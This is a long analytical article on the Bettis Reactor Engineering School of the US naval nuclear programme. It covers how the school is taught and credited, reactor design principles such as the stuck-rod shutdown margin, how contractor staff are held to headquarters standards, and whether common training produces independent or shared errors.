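Krahn writes that the school had a small permanent staff and that working professionals from the laboratory taught most of the courses. He explains that this kept the subjects up to date with technical developments. An engineer who still works on cores knows which heat transfer methods the laboratory has given up and where the present ones are least reliable, whereas a full-time lecturer may go on teaching the methods he used when he last designed a core.

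Bettis probably had practical reasons, too, for using its own engineers as teachers. Few outside professors could have taught the secret material, and Bettis had plenty of experts nearby. According to NASA, Bettis and Knolls together employed about 5,500 people in 2003, most of them scientists and engineers. Neither laboratory did any work outside the naval programme. Courses met for four to six hours a week, so an engineer could teach one while keeping his normal job, although he would also have had to prepare lectures and mark tests.

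The permanent staff, who wrote the 1978 curriculum book, presumably coordinated the courses. Someone had to make sure that the lecturer in plant dynamics could rely on what students had learned in nuclear physics. Part-time teaching makes this harder, because good designers are not always good teachers and a lecturer with an urgent problem at the laboratory may neglect his class. A written curriculum and a final examination limit the harm, but they do not make a poor lecturer easier to understand.

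No published account describes how Bettis chooses its lecturers or checks their teaching. When Rickover's engineers studied at Oak Ridge and MIT, he made sure the instruction met the programme's needs, and he visited students and instructors when he was in the area. He may well have done the same at Bettis, but Duncan does not mention it.

Teaching by working experts also makes a school depend on particular people. In 2003 one of the two laboratories planned to record lectures and discussions by senior specialists who were close to retirement. NASA treats this as a way to preserve technical knowledge across the programme and does not connect it with the Bettis school, but a course taught by such specialists would also have to preserve their knowledge whenever one of them left.

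Krahn's account of the teachers is more than twenty years old. Maxfield's report confirms that the contractor still ran the course in 2024, but not that the laboratory's working engineers still did most of the teaching. If they did, the students were taught by engineers whose proposals they might later have to reject.

### The certificate and its value elsewhere

Duncan does not name the local universities that gave credit for the Bettis certificate around 1980. In 2012, one of the forum users told Llewellyon that Pennsylvania State University had a programme that accepted the credits towards a master's degree in nuclear engineering, provided the student had earned better than a B in each course. Another mentioned Old Dominion University in Virginia, for a degree in engineering management. No university document confirms either claim.

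The arrangement with the Naval Postgraduate School is much better documented. Four of the Bettis courses (mathematics, structural mechanics, heat transfer and reactor dynamics) count as 16 credit hours, and the design project replaces a thesis and counts for another 16. A Bettis graduate then needs four more courses, worth 16 hours, to earn a master's degree in mechanical engineering. Bettis therefore accounts for two thirds of the degree's 48 hours.

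Students normally take the remaining courses by distance learning, one per academic quarter, while they work at headquarters. The standard choices in June 2026 were nanomaterials, mechanical vibration, finite element methods (a way of calculating stresses by dividing a structure into small pieces) and machine learning for autonomous operations. None of these is specifically about reactors. Students have three years to finish. Civilian employees who have completed the Bettis course can enrol, as can naval officers.

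A degree in electrical engineering takes longer, requiring seven further courses worth 28 hours and usually seven quarters. The Naval Postgraduate School's *BRES*, a web page for prospective students, describes the aim as preparing students to analyse electronic systems for military use. The three extra courses suggest that the Bettis curriculum is closer to mechanical than to electrical engineering. This would fit the forum's description of the electrical course as a recent addition in 2012.

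The Navy claims in its recruiting material that the course is at graduate level, and the academic credit is some evidence for this. Monterey places the four Bettis courses in its 3000 series, the lower of its two series of graduate courses. At least three of the four remaining courses for the mechanical engineering degree must come from the more advanced 4000 series. The credit for the design project is more striking, because students normally use a thesis to show that they can carry out a long piece of technical work on their own.

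But the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey is not a fully independent judge. It belongs to the Navy, and the Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs and buys the Navy's ships, sponsors the degree programme. Naval Reactors acts as the programme's subject-matter expert and nominates every student. The school leaves Bettis grades out of a student's average, though this may just be how it normally treats credit from elsewhere.

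If the claim about Pennsylvania State University is true, it would be stronger evidence, because a civilian university has less reason to please Naval Reactors. But credit would show mainly that the subjects and their level matched the university's own. It could not show how well the lecturers taught or whether the course helped graduates find more errors in contractors' proposals. Finding out would require comparing the engineers' decisions before and after Bettis, or with those of colleagues trained elsewhere, which would be hard because the office sends nearly all its new engineers to the same school.

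### Class size, failures, cost and outside review

Duncan, Krahn, NASA and Maxfield do not report how many students attend at a time. Five graduates visited the Puget Sound yard in Bremerton, Washington, in February 2024, but others from their class may have gone to the yard at Newport News, Virginia. Engineers go to one or the other, according to the U.S. Navy's *What to Expect*, an undated recruiting page.

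NASA counted about 300 engineers at headquarters in 2003. If they stayed for ten years on average, headquarters would have needed about thirty new engineers a year to keep its numbers steady, or about fifteen if they stayed for twenty. The true average is unknown, as is the number of times the course runs each year. Either way, a year's new engineers would fit into a single lecture room, which may be another reason why the school has never needed many permanent teachers.

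The same four sources give no failure rate for the school, and such a figure would be hard to interpret. A very high pass rate could mean that the interviews had selected very able people, that the teaching was good or that the examination was too easy. It would be more useful to know what happens to students who fail, especially whether they can repeat the course or have to leave the programme, but none of the published accounts covers this.

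They do not list a separate cost for the school either. According to NASA, both laboratories worked in 2003 under contracts that reimbursed their costs and added a fixed fee, with no performance bonus. Those costs presumably included the hours engineers spent lecturing. If so, the operator of Bettis had no financial reason to reduce the cost of the course and would not have earned a larger fee by improving it.

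There is also no sign of a published outside review. Monterey's decision to grant credit comes closest, but the university's catalogue does not describe how it assessed the Bettis courses or how often it reassesses them. The NASA team that studied Naval Reactors in 2003 looked at the office's safety methods as a whole. It attended one of the programme's training seminars, on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but its account of its meetings does not mention a visit to the Bettis school.

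## The design principles taught and the reactor design project

The subjects taught at Bettis enable an engineer to work out how a proposed plant would behave, but not whether Naval Reactors should accept it. Naval Reactors engineers judge whether a proposal is safe by using technical doctrine, which consists of shared design principles, calculation rules and working habits. The best public statement of the principles is the list of eleven that Congress's Joint Economic Committee printed in 1982 in a volume bearing Rickover's name. Duncan reprints the list after his closing chapter, *Discipline of Technology*. No public syllabus shows whether the Bettis lecturers taught from it, so it is better evidence of what Naval Reactors believed at the end of Rickover's time than of what the school taught.

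### The principles of 1982

A warship's reactor must survive shock and battle damage, run safely near the crew, and be repairable by the crew at sea. Most of the eleven principles follow from these requirements.

Rickover did not want to commit ships and crews to untried systems, and this mattered most in the choice of reactor. Critics in the Navy and the defence establishment wanted a small, light, cheap reactor, usually one that used gas, liquid metal or an organic liquid instead of pressurised water. They accused Naval Reactors of blocking improvements. According to Duncan, the office and its laboratories had studied each type at length. A gas-cooled reactor needed fuel of impossibly high integrity. Liquid metal had worked in a land prototype and in the submarine Seawolf, but the system was corrosive and the coolant highly radioactive. Organic coolant broke down under radiation into a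 tarry substance that fouled the surfaces meant to carry heat away.

Duncan adds that self-interest is unlikely to explain the office's preference, because other navies and civil power programmes around the world also used pressurised water. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Naval Reactors also directed the building of the first large civil nuclear power station in the United States, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and so partly shaped the civil industry's choice. The technical objections to the other reactor types are more convincing.

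Designers were also to choose only materials already proven in the same kind of use, and to prefer those that left the most room for error in buying, manufacture and maintenance. Suppose one pipe alloy is very strong but cracks unless the welder controls the temperature exactly, while a weaker one tolerates an ordinary weld. A designer following this principle would probably choose the weaker alloy and make the pipe thicker, because over decades of repairs some welder will fail to control the temperature exactly.

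These rules would keep out anything new if applied strictly, but Naval Reactors had itself chosen zirconium on early evidence and sent Seawolf to sea with a liquid-metal plant. By 1982 a new design had to pass tests to be accepted. Suppliers put critical components through accelerated life tests, which wear a part out quickly to show how long it will last. Engineers checked the reactor with calculations and full-scale mock-ups, then built a land prototype of the same design as the ship's plant. They could subject the prototype to the disturbances a ship would meet and correct any problems before a crew depended on the design. Specially trained inspectors monitored manufacturing, and the office accepted only equipment that met its specification.

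Even so, designers had to assume equipment would fail, so they provided enough redundancy, such as a spare pump, for the plant to withstand a failure without harm to the ship or crew. But under the last principle on the list, preventing accidents takes priority over coping with them, which makes sense because the crew can't get away from the reactor.

Designers were to minimise the need for operators to act, and to rely mainly on operators rather than automatic controls. The reactor can satisfy both of these seemingly conflicting principles because its cooling water makes it self-regulating. When a ship speeds up, its turbines draw more heat, the water returns to the reactor cooler, and the power rises to meet the demand without anyone moving a control rod. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operation* (1993), part of a handbook on reactor theory, describes this behaviour in water-cooled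 reactors generally.

The operator therefore has little to do during an ordinary change of speed and can concentrate on unusual events. The plant also needs fewer automatic controls, which could fail. But operators must then handle the unusual events themselves, so the plant's safety depends on how well they are trained. For this reason, Rickover required operators to train on working reactors and did not accept simulators as a substitute.

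### Margins and errors in calculation

Krasik (1959), in *Naval Reactors Physics Handbook*, gives a more exact reason for leaving margins. Sidney Krasik managed physics and mathematics at Bettis and edited the handbook for designers, with sponsorship from Naval Reactors. The handbook was classified until 2022, and the released version omits 112 pages on the reactors of the Nautilus prototype.

Physicists describe a chain reaction by a number, k, the ratio of fissions in one generation to fissions in the generation before. The reaction is steady when k = 1 and the reactor is critical, dies out when k is below 1, and grows when k is above 1. Reactivity measures the distance from critical and equals (k − 1)/k, so a reactor with a reactivity of −0.05 (−5 per cent) is safely below critical.

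In 1959, designers could calculate the reactivity of a cold core with evenly spread fuel to within 2 per cent. Allowing for the other effects in a particular design introduced an error of 1 to 2 per cent, provided the designers had recognised them all. The error in predicting how reactivity would change over the core's life was 2 to 5 per cent. Krasik gives about 5 per cent as the minimum acceptable shutdown margin for a reactor in its most reactive condition. Several of these errors in the same direction could have used up that entire margin.

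Krasik therefore thought that calculation alone could not guarantee a reactor's performance. Every reactor in the naval programme had needed a critical experiment, in which physicists build a nuclear mock-up of the core and measure how it behaves. They could measure directly how far the rods shut the mock-up down. Because the mock-up could not run at operating temperature, they still had to calculate whether the hot reactor would have enough reactivity to last. They checked the same methods against the cold mock-up to decide how far to trust those calculations.

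Modern computers have presumably made the errors much smaller, but an engineer still needs to know their size to judge whether a margin is adequate.

### The design project

The Bettis course ended with a project in which students designed a naval reactor. According to Krahn, who describes the school before July 2003, students received at the start a performance specification that their core had to meet. The work ranged from mechanical design and thermal-hydraulic calculations (which show how heat passes from the fuel into the flowing water) to safety analysis. The safety calculations had to satisfy Naval Reactors' normal requirements. Krahn's example is that the core had to shut down safely with one control rod stuck out.

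He does not say how long the project took, whether students worked alone or in teams, or who marked the designs. The school still taught a design course in June 2026.

Krasik's account of professional reactor design suggests why such a project would be hard. A designer has to answer three questions about the core:

- Can the control system shut it down in its most reactive condition?
- Does it have enough spare reactivity to last for its intended life and to let the ship manoeuvre?
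- How is the power distributed within it at each stage of its life?

The answers depend on one another. A student who adds fuel to make the core last longer also increases the reactivity that the rods must offset. The rods also affect where the core produces heat. Fuel beside an inserted rod burns more slowly, so late in the core's life it is richer than the fuel around it. When the operators withdraw the rod, water fills its channel and the neutron flux rises there. The rich fuel next to the channel can then run much hotter than the average, and the student has to return to the heat transfer calculations.

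The mechanical design also limits the choices. Krasik points out that once designers have settled the number and span of the rods, the physicist can only calculate how much control they provide. A student who left the shutdown calculation until the end might have to start again with a different arrangement of rods.

### The stuck-rod rule

Control rods contain a material, such as hafnium, that absorbs neutrons. A rod's worth is the amount by which inserting it lowers the reactivity. A core's excess reactivity is the reactivity it would have with every rod withdrawn. Designers provide some excess because the core loses reactivity as it heats up and uses its fuel.

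To apply the rule, an engineer assumes that the strongest rod stays fully withdrawn while all the others go in. The core must still be below critical. The Department of Energy handbook calls the amount by which it is below critical the shutdown margin, and gives 1 to 5 per cent as the typical requirement. The margin must exist at all times, even while the reactor is running, so that the failure of a single rod cannot prevent a shutdown.

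If the worths of the rods simply add up, the calculation is short:

reactivity with the strongest rod out = excess reactivity − (total rod worth − worth of the strongest rod)

The table applies it to two cores. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the Bettis project or any naval reactor.

| | Strongest rod worth 0.03 | Strongest rod worth 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess reactivity | 0.15 | 0.15 |
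| Total rod worth | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reactivity with all rods in | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Reactivity with the strongest rod out | 0.15 − 0.17 = −0.02 | 0.15 − 0.14 = +0.01 |
| k with the strongest rod out | about 0.98 | about 1.01 |
| Result | Shuts down | Fails to shut down |

The values of k come from rearranging the definition of reactivity, which gives k = 1/(1 − reactivity). Both cores have the same total rod worth and are equally far below critical with all their rods in, but one fails because too much of its control depends on a single rod. With these totals, the strongest rod must be worth less than 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. If the designer must also keep a margin of 0.01, the limit falls to 0.04.

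A student whose core failed could reduce the excess reactivity, which would probably shorten the core's life, or divide the control among more rods. Real rods influence one another, so their worths do not add up exactly. Krasik's handbook also notes that a rod has little effect far from its position. A stuck rod therefore leaves part of the core poorly controlled, however strong the other rods are.

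The Shippingport reactor shows the rule in a real design. It had 32 hafnium rods, and the same handbook states that it had to remain below critical with one of them stuck fully out. Measurements on a mock-up indicated that it would. The designers estimated the control they needed as a series of changes in k, which are close to changes in reactivity but not quite the same:

- 0.07 for the cold shutdown margin
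- 0.04 for the change from cold to hot
- 0.04 for xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons
- 0.12 for the loss of reactivity over the core's life

The total is 0.27. The last three items, 0.20 in all, make up the excess reactivity that the cold, fresh core needed. With all the rods in, the core was about 0.07 below critical. The average rod was worth only about 0.008, so a single rod could have been several times stronger than average without breaking the rule.

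A core with few rods has less room for such differences. According to the *Pm-1 Reactor Core Final Design Report*, the PM-1, a small water-cooled reactor, had six rods. Its designers made sure it would keep a shutdown margin with one rod stuck completely out, or with two stuck in their operating positions.

The rule also applies to civil reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses them in the United States, assumes in its definition of *Shutdown margin* that the strongest rod assembly is fully withdrawn. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) quote a general design criterion that requires an appropriate margin for malfunctions such as stuck rods. An engineer could therefore learn the rule at a good university, but the Bettis project gave the government's own engineers practice in applying it before they had authority to approve a contractor's proposal.

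### Judging a contractor's claim

A laboratory might report that the rods of a new core are worth 0.20 in total and that the core is 0.05 below critical with all of them inserted. These figures fit both cores in the table. An engineer who has had to get his own design to pass should notice that the worth of the strongest rod is missing.

He should also ask what condition the core was in when it was tested. At Shippingport, the change from cold to hot lowered k by about 0.04. The same drop would leave the failing core in the table about 0.03 below critical while hot, even with its strongest rod out. It would appear to have shut down, but would become critical again as it cooled. Xenon also suppresses reactivity, which returns as the xenon decays in the few days after shutdown. A laboratory that tested the core only when it was hot or full of xenon could report a margin that would later disappear.

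The engineer would also want to know whether the laboratory had measured the margin or calculated it. The passing core in the table has a margin of 0.02, which is no larger than the error Krasik gave in 1959 for even the simplest cold core.

A checklist could include all these questions, and Krahn reports no case in which a Bettis graduate caught an error that a checklist would have missed. The project seems more likely to help when a proposal changes several quantities at once. Suppose the laboratory offers to strengthen the central rod of the passing core, raising its worth from 0.03 to 0.06 and the total from 0.20 to 0.23. The laboratory could truthfully claim that it had made the control system stronger, because with all the rods in, the core would now be 0.08 below critical instead of 0.05. But with the central rod stuck out, the core would still be only 0.02 below critical, because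 the other rods have not changed.

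## How the same standards reach contractor engineers

A mistake like the one about the central rod does the least harm when the laboratory's own engineers find it before the proposal goes to Washington. They are more likely to find it if they know the rules headquarters will use to judge the proposal. At Oak Ridge in the 1950s, government and contractor engineers learned these subjects in the same classrooms. They probably do not at Bettis, but Naval Reactors has other ways of holding contractor staff to its standards, and some of them reach far more people than the school could.

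### Who attends the Bettis school

The detailed accounts all describe students on the government side. Duncan, Krahn and the Navy's recruiting pages cover newly hired headquarters engineers. The Naval Postgraduate School's programme for Bettis graduates likewise admits only people whom Naval Reactors nominates.

The best evidence that laboratory employees have studied at the Bettis school is an undated recruiting text for Bettis, used by the Naval Nuclear Laboratory in a chamber of commerce directory. According to the text, recruits may go to Nuclear Power School, study for a degree at night or "attend the on-site reactor engineering school", which is almost certainly the Bettis school. The text mentions more than fifty years of work at Bettis and "this new century", so it probably dates from the early 2000s.

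But this is an advertisement listing things an employee might do, and it names nobody who did them. It also doesn't specify whether an employee would take the whole course or only one or two subjects. The 1978 timetable required at least 50 hours a week, even if only half the classes were lectures, and no one could combine that with a normal job. Single subjects seem more likely, unless the laboratory released people for half a year.

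In the forum thread *Bettis Reactor Engineering School (BRES) Info*, an anonymous user, bevans (2017), wrote that the school was exclusively for Naval Reactors engineers, but this user was still considering applying and had no first-hand knowledge. Another user, who had worked at Bettis, did not remember a school as such. If that memory is right, the course is unlikely to have been a routine part of a laboratory career.

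The Naval Nuclear Laboratory also has its own programme for engineers it expects to become leaders. A recruiting brochure describes three years of demanding projects, during which the engineer studies for an advanced degree. The programme ends with a twelve-month technical project, which is longer than the entire Bettis course. The evidence is too weak to call the Bettis school a joint course for government and contractor engineers, though some laboratory employees may well have attended it.

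### Laboratory engineers as teachers

The evidence that laboratory staff taught at the school is firmer. Larry Foulke, who rose through management at Bettis and Westinghouse, taught nuclear engineering there from 1969 to 1972, according to his 2022 obituary in the University Times, a University of Pittsburgh newspaper. The school therefore existed by 1969, nine years before the curriculum book Duncan relied on.

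Foulke finished his doctorate at MIT in 1967 and served in the Army's reactor programme until 1968. He began teaching at about 32, when he could have had little experience of naval reactors. He may not have been typical of the lecturers, but the working professionals whom Krahn praises were evidently not all veterans of the laboratory.

The lecturers may also have learned the government's standards by teaching. Someone who prepares students to meet Naval Reactors' safety requirements has to know those requirements well, and can learn from the students' questions what headquarters cares about. But the effect must have been small. If each of the ten subjects in 1978 had one or two lecturers, the school used ten to twenty people at a time from a laboratory that employed thousands.

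Laboratory staff also teach outside the school. According to NASA, headquarters often asked the laboratories in 2003 to train its people in technical subjects and in methods for finding the root cause of a failure. Knolls also ran a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The instructors explained how the rocket's seals failed and what happened before the launch, then led a discussion of the engineering lessons and why managers should seek out dissent.

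Between 1996 and May 2003, Knolls gave this seminar 143 times to more than 5,000 people in the naval programme, or about 35 at a time. Naval Reactors had only about 620 people at headquarters and in the field, so most of the audience must have come from the laboratories, the shipyards or the fleet. NASA does not break the total down by group. The seminar is still the best public example of a single safety lesson reaching the whole programme, although a three-hour session can teach an attitude but little engineering.

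### Contractor posts under headquarters rules

In the early 1950s each contractor chose and educated its own staff, and Naval Reactors assessed the results. By the time Krahn wrote, headquarters also required contractors to follow its criteria for selecting, training and qualifying people in posts pivotal to nuclear safety.

Krahn gives three examples and adds that there were a number of others:

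- test engineers at private and naval shipyards
- startup physicists, whom the laboratories provide for refuellings and for the first startup of a core
- the laboratories' members of joint test groups, which monitor the testing of reactor plants

Headquarters explains the basic requirements in technical directives, and its field representatives check at each site that the employer carries them out. The government owns the naval shipyards, so their test engineers are not strictly contractor staff, but they fall under the same rules. Contractors usually discuss major personnel changes with Naval Reactors before making them, which gives the office some influence over posts for which it has no written criteria.

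As of 2003, according to NASA, a joint test group approved test documents and results on site when a shipyard built a nuclear submarine. The shipyard's chief test engineer led the group, which also included a representative of the Naval Reactors field office, a senior officer from the ship's crew and a test engineer from the laboratory that designed the plant. All members had to be qualified on that plant, and their decisions had to be unanimous.

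Suppose a pump bearing runs hotter than expected during a test but stays within its limit. The shipyard wants to continue because a delay costs money, but the laboratory's engineer suspects that the bearing is misaligned. The unanimity rule prevents the others from outvoting him, so they have to satisfy him or find out what is wrong. The rule works only if he understands the plant well enough for his doubts to be justified, which may be why headquarters does not leave his training entirely to his employer.

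Members of the group can also stop an operation at any time if the plant is or might become unsafe. The shift test engineer, a shipyard employee who directs each test with the officer in charge of the ship's engineering watch, can do the same. The chief test engineer has normally worked as a shift test engineer on earlier submarines, and so has practised stopping tests before taking charge of a whole test programme.

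Much of what contractor test engineers need to know is in the test procedure. Either the laboratory or the shipyard drafts it, the other agrees to it, and headquarters approves it. Three months before the test, the shipyard prepares a version for use on board. If the shipyard then wants a change, it asks the laboratory, which either rejects the request or sends it to headquarters. Test engineers therefore work from a government-approved procedure even if they have never attended a class with a government engineer.

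Headquarters audits the shipyards and training sites every two years. About twenty senior people take part, and the audit covers training as well as the work. The engineers responsible for a requirement are expected to join, so that they see whether people on the site can follow the requirement. Between audits, field office staff watch the work, usually unannounced, on any of the three daily shifts.

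Government field offices also visit the laboratories often. In the early 1990s the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, reviewed three years of oversight at the laboratories. According to NASA's account of the review, the field offices had carried out 919 formal audits, or about six a week, and almost all the problems they found were minor. The audits covered safety, health and the environment, so the figures show close oversight but not how often the government found an employee without the proper qualification.

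### The startup physicist

Designers predict how far the operators must withdraw the control rods before a new core becomes critical, and the prediction may be wrong. Physicists in any reactor programme can test it as the rods come out. They place a weak source of neutrons in the core and count the neutrons that reach a detector. While k is below 1, each neutron from the source leads on average to this many neutrons in total:

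1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The count rate therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − k), and its inverse falls towards zero as k approaches 1. Each time the count rate doubles, the core is about half as far from critical as it was before.

Suppose the inverse count rate is 0.10, in arbitrary units, with the rods withdrawn 40 centimetres, and 0.05 at 50 centimetres. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 60 centimetres. If the laboratory predicted 61, the core is behaving much as expected. If it predicted 75, the core is more reactive than its designers believed, and someone must explain the difference before the rods move again. In practice the points rarely lie on a straight line, so the physicist has to repeat the estimate after each step.

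The naval procedure is not public, so this example is only an illustration, but it suggests why headquarters would set criteria for this post. A startup physicist needs the nuclear physics and reactor theory that the Bettis school teaches to government engineers, and must also be willing to interrupt a startup that a shipyard and a crew have spent months preparing for.

Headquarters issues the qualification directive, Bettis or Knolls provides a physicist who is supposed to meet it, and the field representative monitors whether the laboratory follows it. Krahn does not describe the training, and no public source shows who examines the candidate, what the examination covers or when the qualification expires.

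Two recruiting texts give some idea of the laboratory's role. According to its directory text, Bettis offers employees with leadership skills and management potential a year or two at a shipyard, overseeing reactor tests or refuellings. Startup physicists may gain experience this way, though the text does not mention them. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's advertisement for a related job, *Reactor Refueling Engineer Intermediate*, lists refuelling or plant qualifications and continued technical training as requirements. The work includes starting up and shutting down the plant, so the laboratory evidently uses formal qualifications for staff who work close to a reactor.

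According to NASA, before major events such as the first criticality, headquarters picks critical components and traces their history, including the training records of the people who installed them and the qualifications of those who tested them. A headquarters team then examines the crew, and the director of Naval Reactors personally authorises the startup. Once the reactor is critical, the test staff take physics measurements and compare them with preset limits.

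An auditor could ask to see the physicist's training records in the same way, but NASA's examples all concern components. A records check would find a missing certificate more easily than it would identify a physicist who had passed the examination without understanding the method.

### Contractor staff at the operators' schools

Contractor employees' attendance is better documented at the Navy's schools for operators than at the school for designers. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Nuclear Operations Program*, an undated recruiting page, describes fifteen months of training for engineers it hires. They spend the first six months at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, where they study mathematics, electrical engineering, heat transfer and fluid flow, chemistry, materials, radiological fundamentals, reactor dynamics and plant operations. The other nine months are on-the-job training.

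Naval students follow much the same path, but their practical stage is about three months shorter. The laboratory's recruits then work one-on-one with Navy personnel. Because the laboratories provide some of the Navy's operator training, many of these recruits presumably go on to help teach sailors. The page does not make clear whether recruits and sailors share classes in Charleston.

The contractor's engineers may be better prepared here than the government's. A headquarters engineer spends two or three weeks at a prototype, long enough to see what operators do but not to become one. An engineer from the laboratory's programme has had months of practice. When headquarters proposes a new operating procedure, that engineer may be the first to notice that a watch officer would have to read two distant gauges at once.

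The programme is for people who will work with operating plants. A core designer at Bettis does not need it, and nothing suggests that most designers take it. The directory lists Nuclear Power School for Bettis employees in general, but only as one of several choices.

### Manuals and other written standards

Most contractor engineers probably learn Naval Reactors' standards by using its documents. According to NASA, the office keeps a uniform set of technical manuals and specifications for designing, building, operating and maintaining reactors, and revises them as experience accumulates. Some of these documents prescribe the methods for safety analysis and engineering models, so a laboratory cannot choose a calculation because it gives a convenient answer.

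Krasik's 1959 physics handbook is an early example. A designer and a government reviewer who had both read it would start with the same minimum shutdown margin and the same estimate of how far off a calculation could be, so they could argue about the core rather than the standard. No public source connects the handbook to the Bettis school, though it would have been a natural textbook there.

Documents reach every engineer who needs them, including those who never attend a course. But if a specification gives a limit without the reason for it, engineers may propose changes to a rule they do not understand, as the young engineers who annoyed Rickover did. Naval Reactors encourages its people to write what NASA calls "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for technical decisions. Most of the technical requirements are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many come with such an explanation.

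Some skills are hard to put in writing. By 2003 the programme had begun to appoint experts at its laboratories and contractors as "process sponsors" in more than two dozen specialities, including welding, brazing, heat treatment and software control. A company that has trouble with a weld can consult the welding sponsor, who also advises other companies and can pass on what has worked elsewhere. The engineers responsible for the component still make the decision.

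### Whether a contractor can teach its own overseers

Learning from a laboratory could make a government engineer a poorer judge of its work. A young engineer may hesitate, out of loyalty, to reject a former teacher's work. The risk that teacher and student may share the same mistaken assumption seems more serious.

Suppose a lecturer at Bettis teaches a method for finding the hottest part of a core, and the method assumes that streams of cooling water mix thoroughly. Two years later, a former student reviews a Bettis proposal based on the same method. He can check the figures and the arithmetic, but he may never question the mixing, because he learned it as part of the calculation. If he doesn't question it and the water mixes poorly, the review will miss the error and the fuel will run hotter than either engineer expects, even though both did honest work.

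Several features of the programme could protect the student's independence. For each feature, the table lists evidence from the wider programme separately from evidence about the school.

| Safeguard | In the wider programme | At the Bettis school |
|---|---|---|
| Government control of content | The director supervises the laboratories directly, by law (NASA) | The design project had to meet Naval Reactors' safety requirements (Krahn); who approves the syllabus is not public |
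| Separate examinations | Senior headquarters engineers examine junior ones on their work (Krahn) | The school had its own final examination around 1980 (Duncan); who set it is not public |
| Ban on social contact | Rickover applied one to field representatives and their families (Duncan) | No evidence of a ban for students |
| Power to refuse proposals | Headquarters engineers approve, amend or reject them (NASA) | Graduates use it at headquarters, after they have left the school |

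Government control of the content could address both concerns if headquarters engineers examined the course closely. The director's legal authority over the laboratories would allow this. But the school's own staff wrote the 1978 curriculum book, and nobody has published an account of headquarters changing a course.

Separate examinations help less than they seem to, because the senior engineers who question a junior at headquarters have mostly come up through the same programme, and many presumably studied at Bettis too. They would catch a student who had learned a method badly, but would be less likely to catch a fault in a method they may have learned there themselves.

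A ban on social contact protects against loyalty but does nothing about shared assumptions. It would also be hard to apply strictly to students who spend six months at the laboratory and need to ask their lecturers questions. An engineer will use the power to refuse proposals only if he suspects that something is wrong.

Headquarters could also put pressure on its contractors. The foreword to Duncan's book describes contractors who feared Rickover because he controlled very large sums in contracts, and executives who lost their jobs after challenging his authority. A Bettis lecturer in those years had good reason to teach what headquarters wanted to hear. If lecturers did so, students would have returned to Washington with the office's own opinions, now endorsed by the laboratory, and any mistaken ones would have become even harder to correct.

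A shared mistake is best caught by someone who learned the subject elsewhere. According to NASA, headquarters does not normally examine all the laboratories' calculations in depth, but when it wants such a review, it can ask one laboratory to check the other's work. In 2003 this brought in engineers with a different employer and different habits. By 2024 one company operated both laboratories, which may have made the check less independent, although the two sites presumably keep some technical traditions of their own.

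The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee of experts also assess the design of each new class of reactor in detail. Their reviewers work mainly on civil reactors and do not depend on the Bettis school for training. But new classes are rare, and this review does not cover the much more frequent changes to valves, procedures and specifications on existing ships.

The results of physical tests don't depend on what engineers were taught. If Bettis and headquarters both misjudged a core's reactivity, the neutron counts at startup would differ from the prediction. Faulty assumptions about accidents are harder to detect this way, because testing them directly could mean melting a ship's core.

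Naval Reactors could check its own correspondence for signs of the lecturers' influence. All its new engineers study at Bettis, whether they later deal with proposals from Bettis or from Knolls. If the school made them too trusting of Bettis's methods, they should have objected to Bettis proposals less often than to Knolls proposals of similar difficulty and quality. No such comparison appears to be public.

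## Whether common training produces common practice

The argument for a common course is that people who have learned the same things bring the same premises to a decision, so separate organisations decide alike without a new order each time. For example, an engineer at headquarters and another at Knolls might separately receive the same report on a new core, giving a shutdown margin measured while the core was hot. Both have learned that a core gains reactivity as it cools, so both ask for the cold figure before they agree to anything.

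### Training as a substitute for orders

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, some about facts and some about what matters. A superior can supply a premise by giving an order, but has to do so every time, whereas training supplies it in advance. Simon thought training worked best where the same elements recur in many decisions, and said it could provide facts, a way of framing the problem, approved solutions and values.

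The stuck-rod rule in the Bettis design project is an approved solution of this kind. The reactor theory course gave students the background to understand the rule. Values are harder to teach in six months. Storm Kauffman, then director of reactor safety and analysis at Naval Reactors, discussed them at a 2003 hearing of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that reviews safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites. He said Naval Reactors hired people straight from college partly to teach them an open, sceptical attitude from the start. In his view, someone who had learned to ask the right questions could move from materials to radiological controls and still manage well.

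Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, called this kind of coordination the standardisation of skills in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979). His example is a surgeon and an anaesthetist who can remove an appendix together while hardly speaking, because each knows from training what the other will do. He contrasted it with direct supervision and standard procedures. Standardised skills suit work that is too complex to write down as a procedure, but they leave professionals considerable discretion, so two well-trained surgeons may still operate differently.

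Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) is the classic study of this idea in a government agency. He studied five districts of the US Forest Service, whose rangers worked far from Washington and under pressure from local ranchers and loggers. They still made decisions much as headquarters wanted, and mostly did so willingly. Kaufman attributed this partly to their shared training in forestry and to the way the service chose and promoted them. But the rangers also had a detailed manual, kept work diaries and received regular inspections, so the study can't show how consistent their decisions would have been with the training alone.

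Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, applied similar reasoning to dangerous technology in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987). Operators of such technology need to act alike but also need freedom to respond to events that their procedures don't cover. Weick argued that a strong culture can provide both, because people who share assumptions can act separately and still coordinate. He also warned that a team of similar people notices less than a varied one.

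### Shared errors

Weick's warning matters most where one person checks another's work. Suppose a set of proposals contains 1,000 errors, and the laboratory reviewer and the headquarters reviewer each miss one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about 10 errors get past both (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose each reviewer still misses 100 errors, but both miss the same 50 because they learned the same false assumption. Each independently misses another 50 of the remaining 950, so about three of those get past both. In total, about 53 errors survive, roughly five times as many as before. Each reviewer is still as accurate as they were, so an examination that tested them separately would not reveal the problem.

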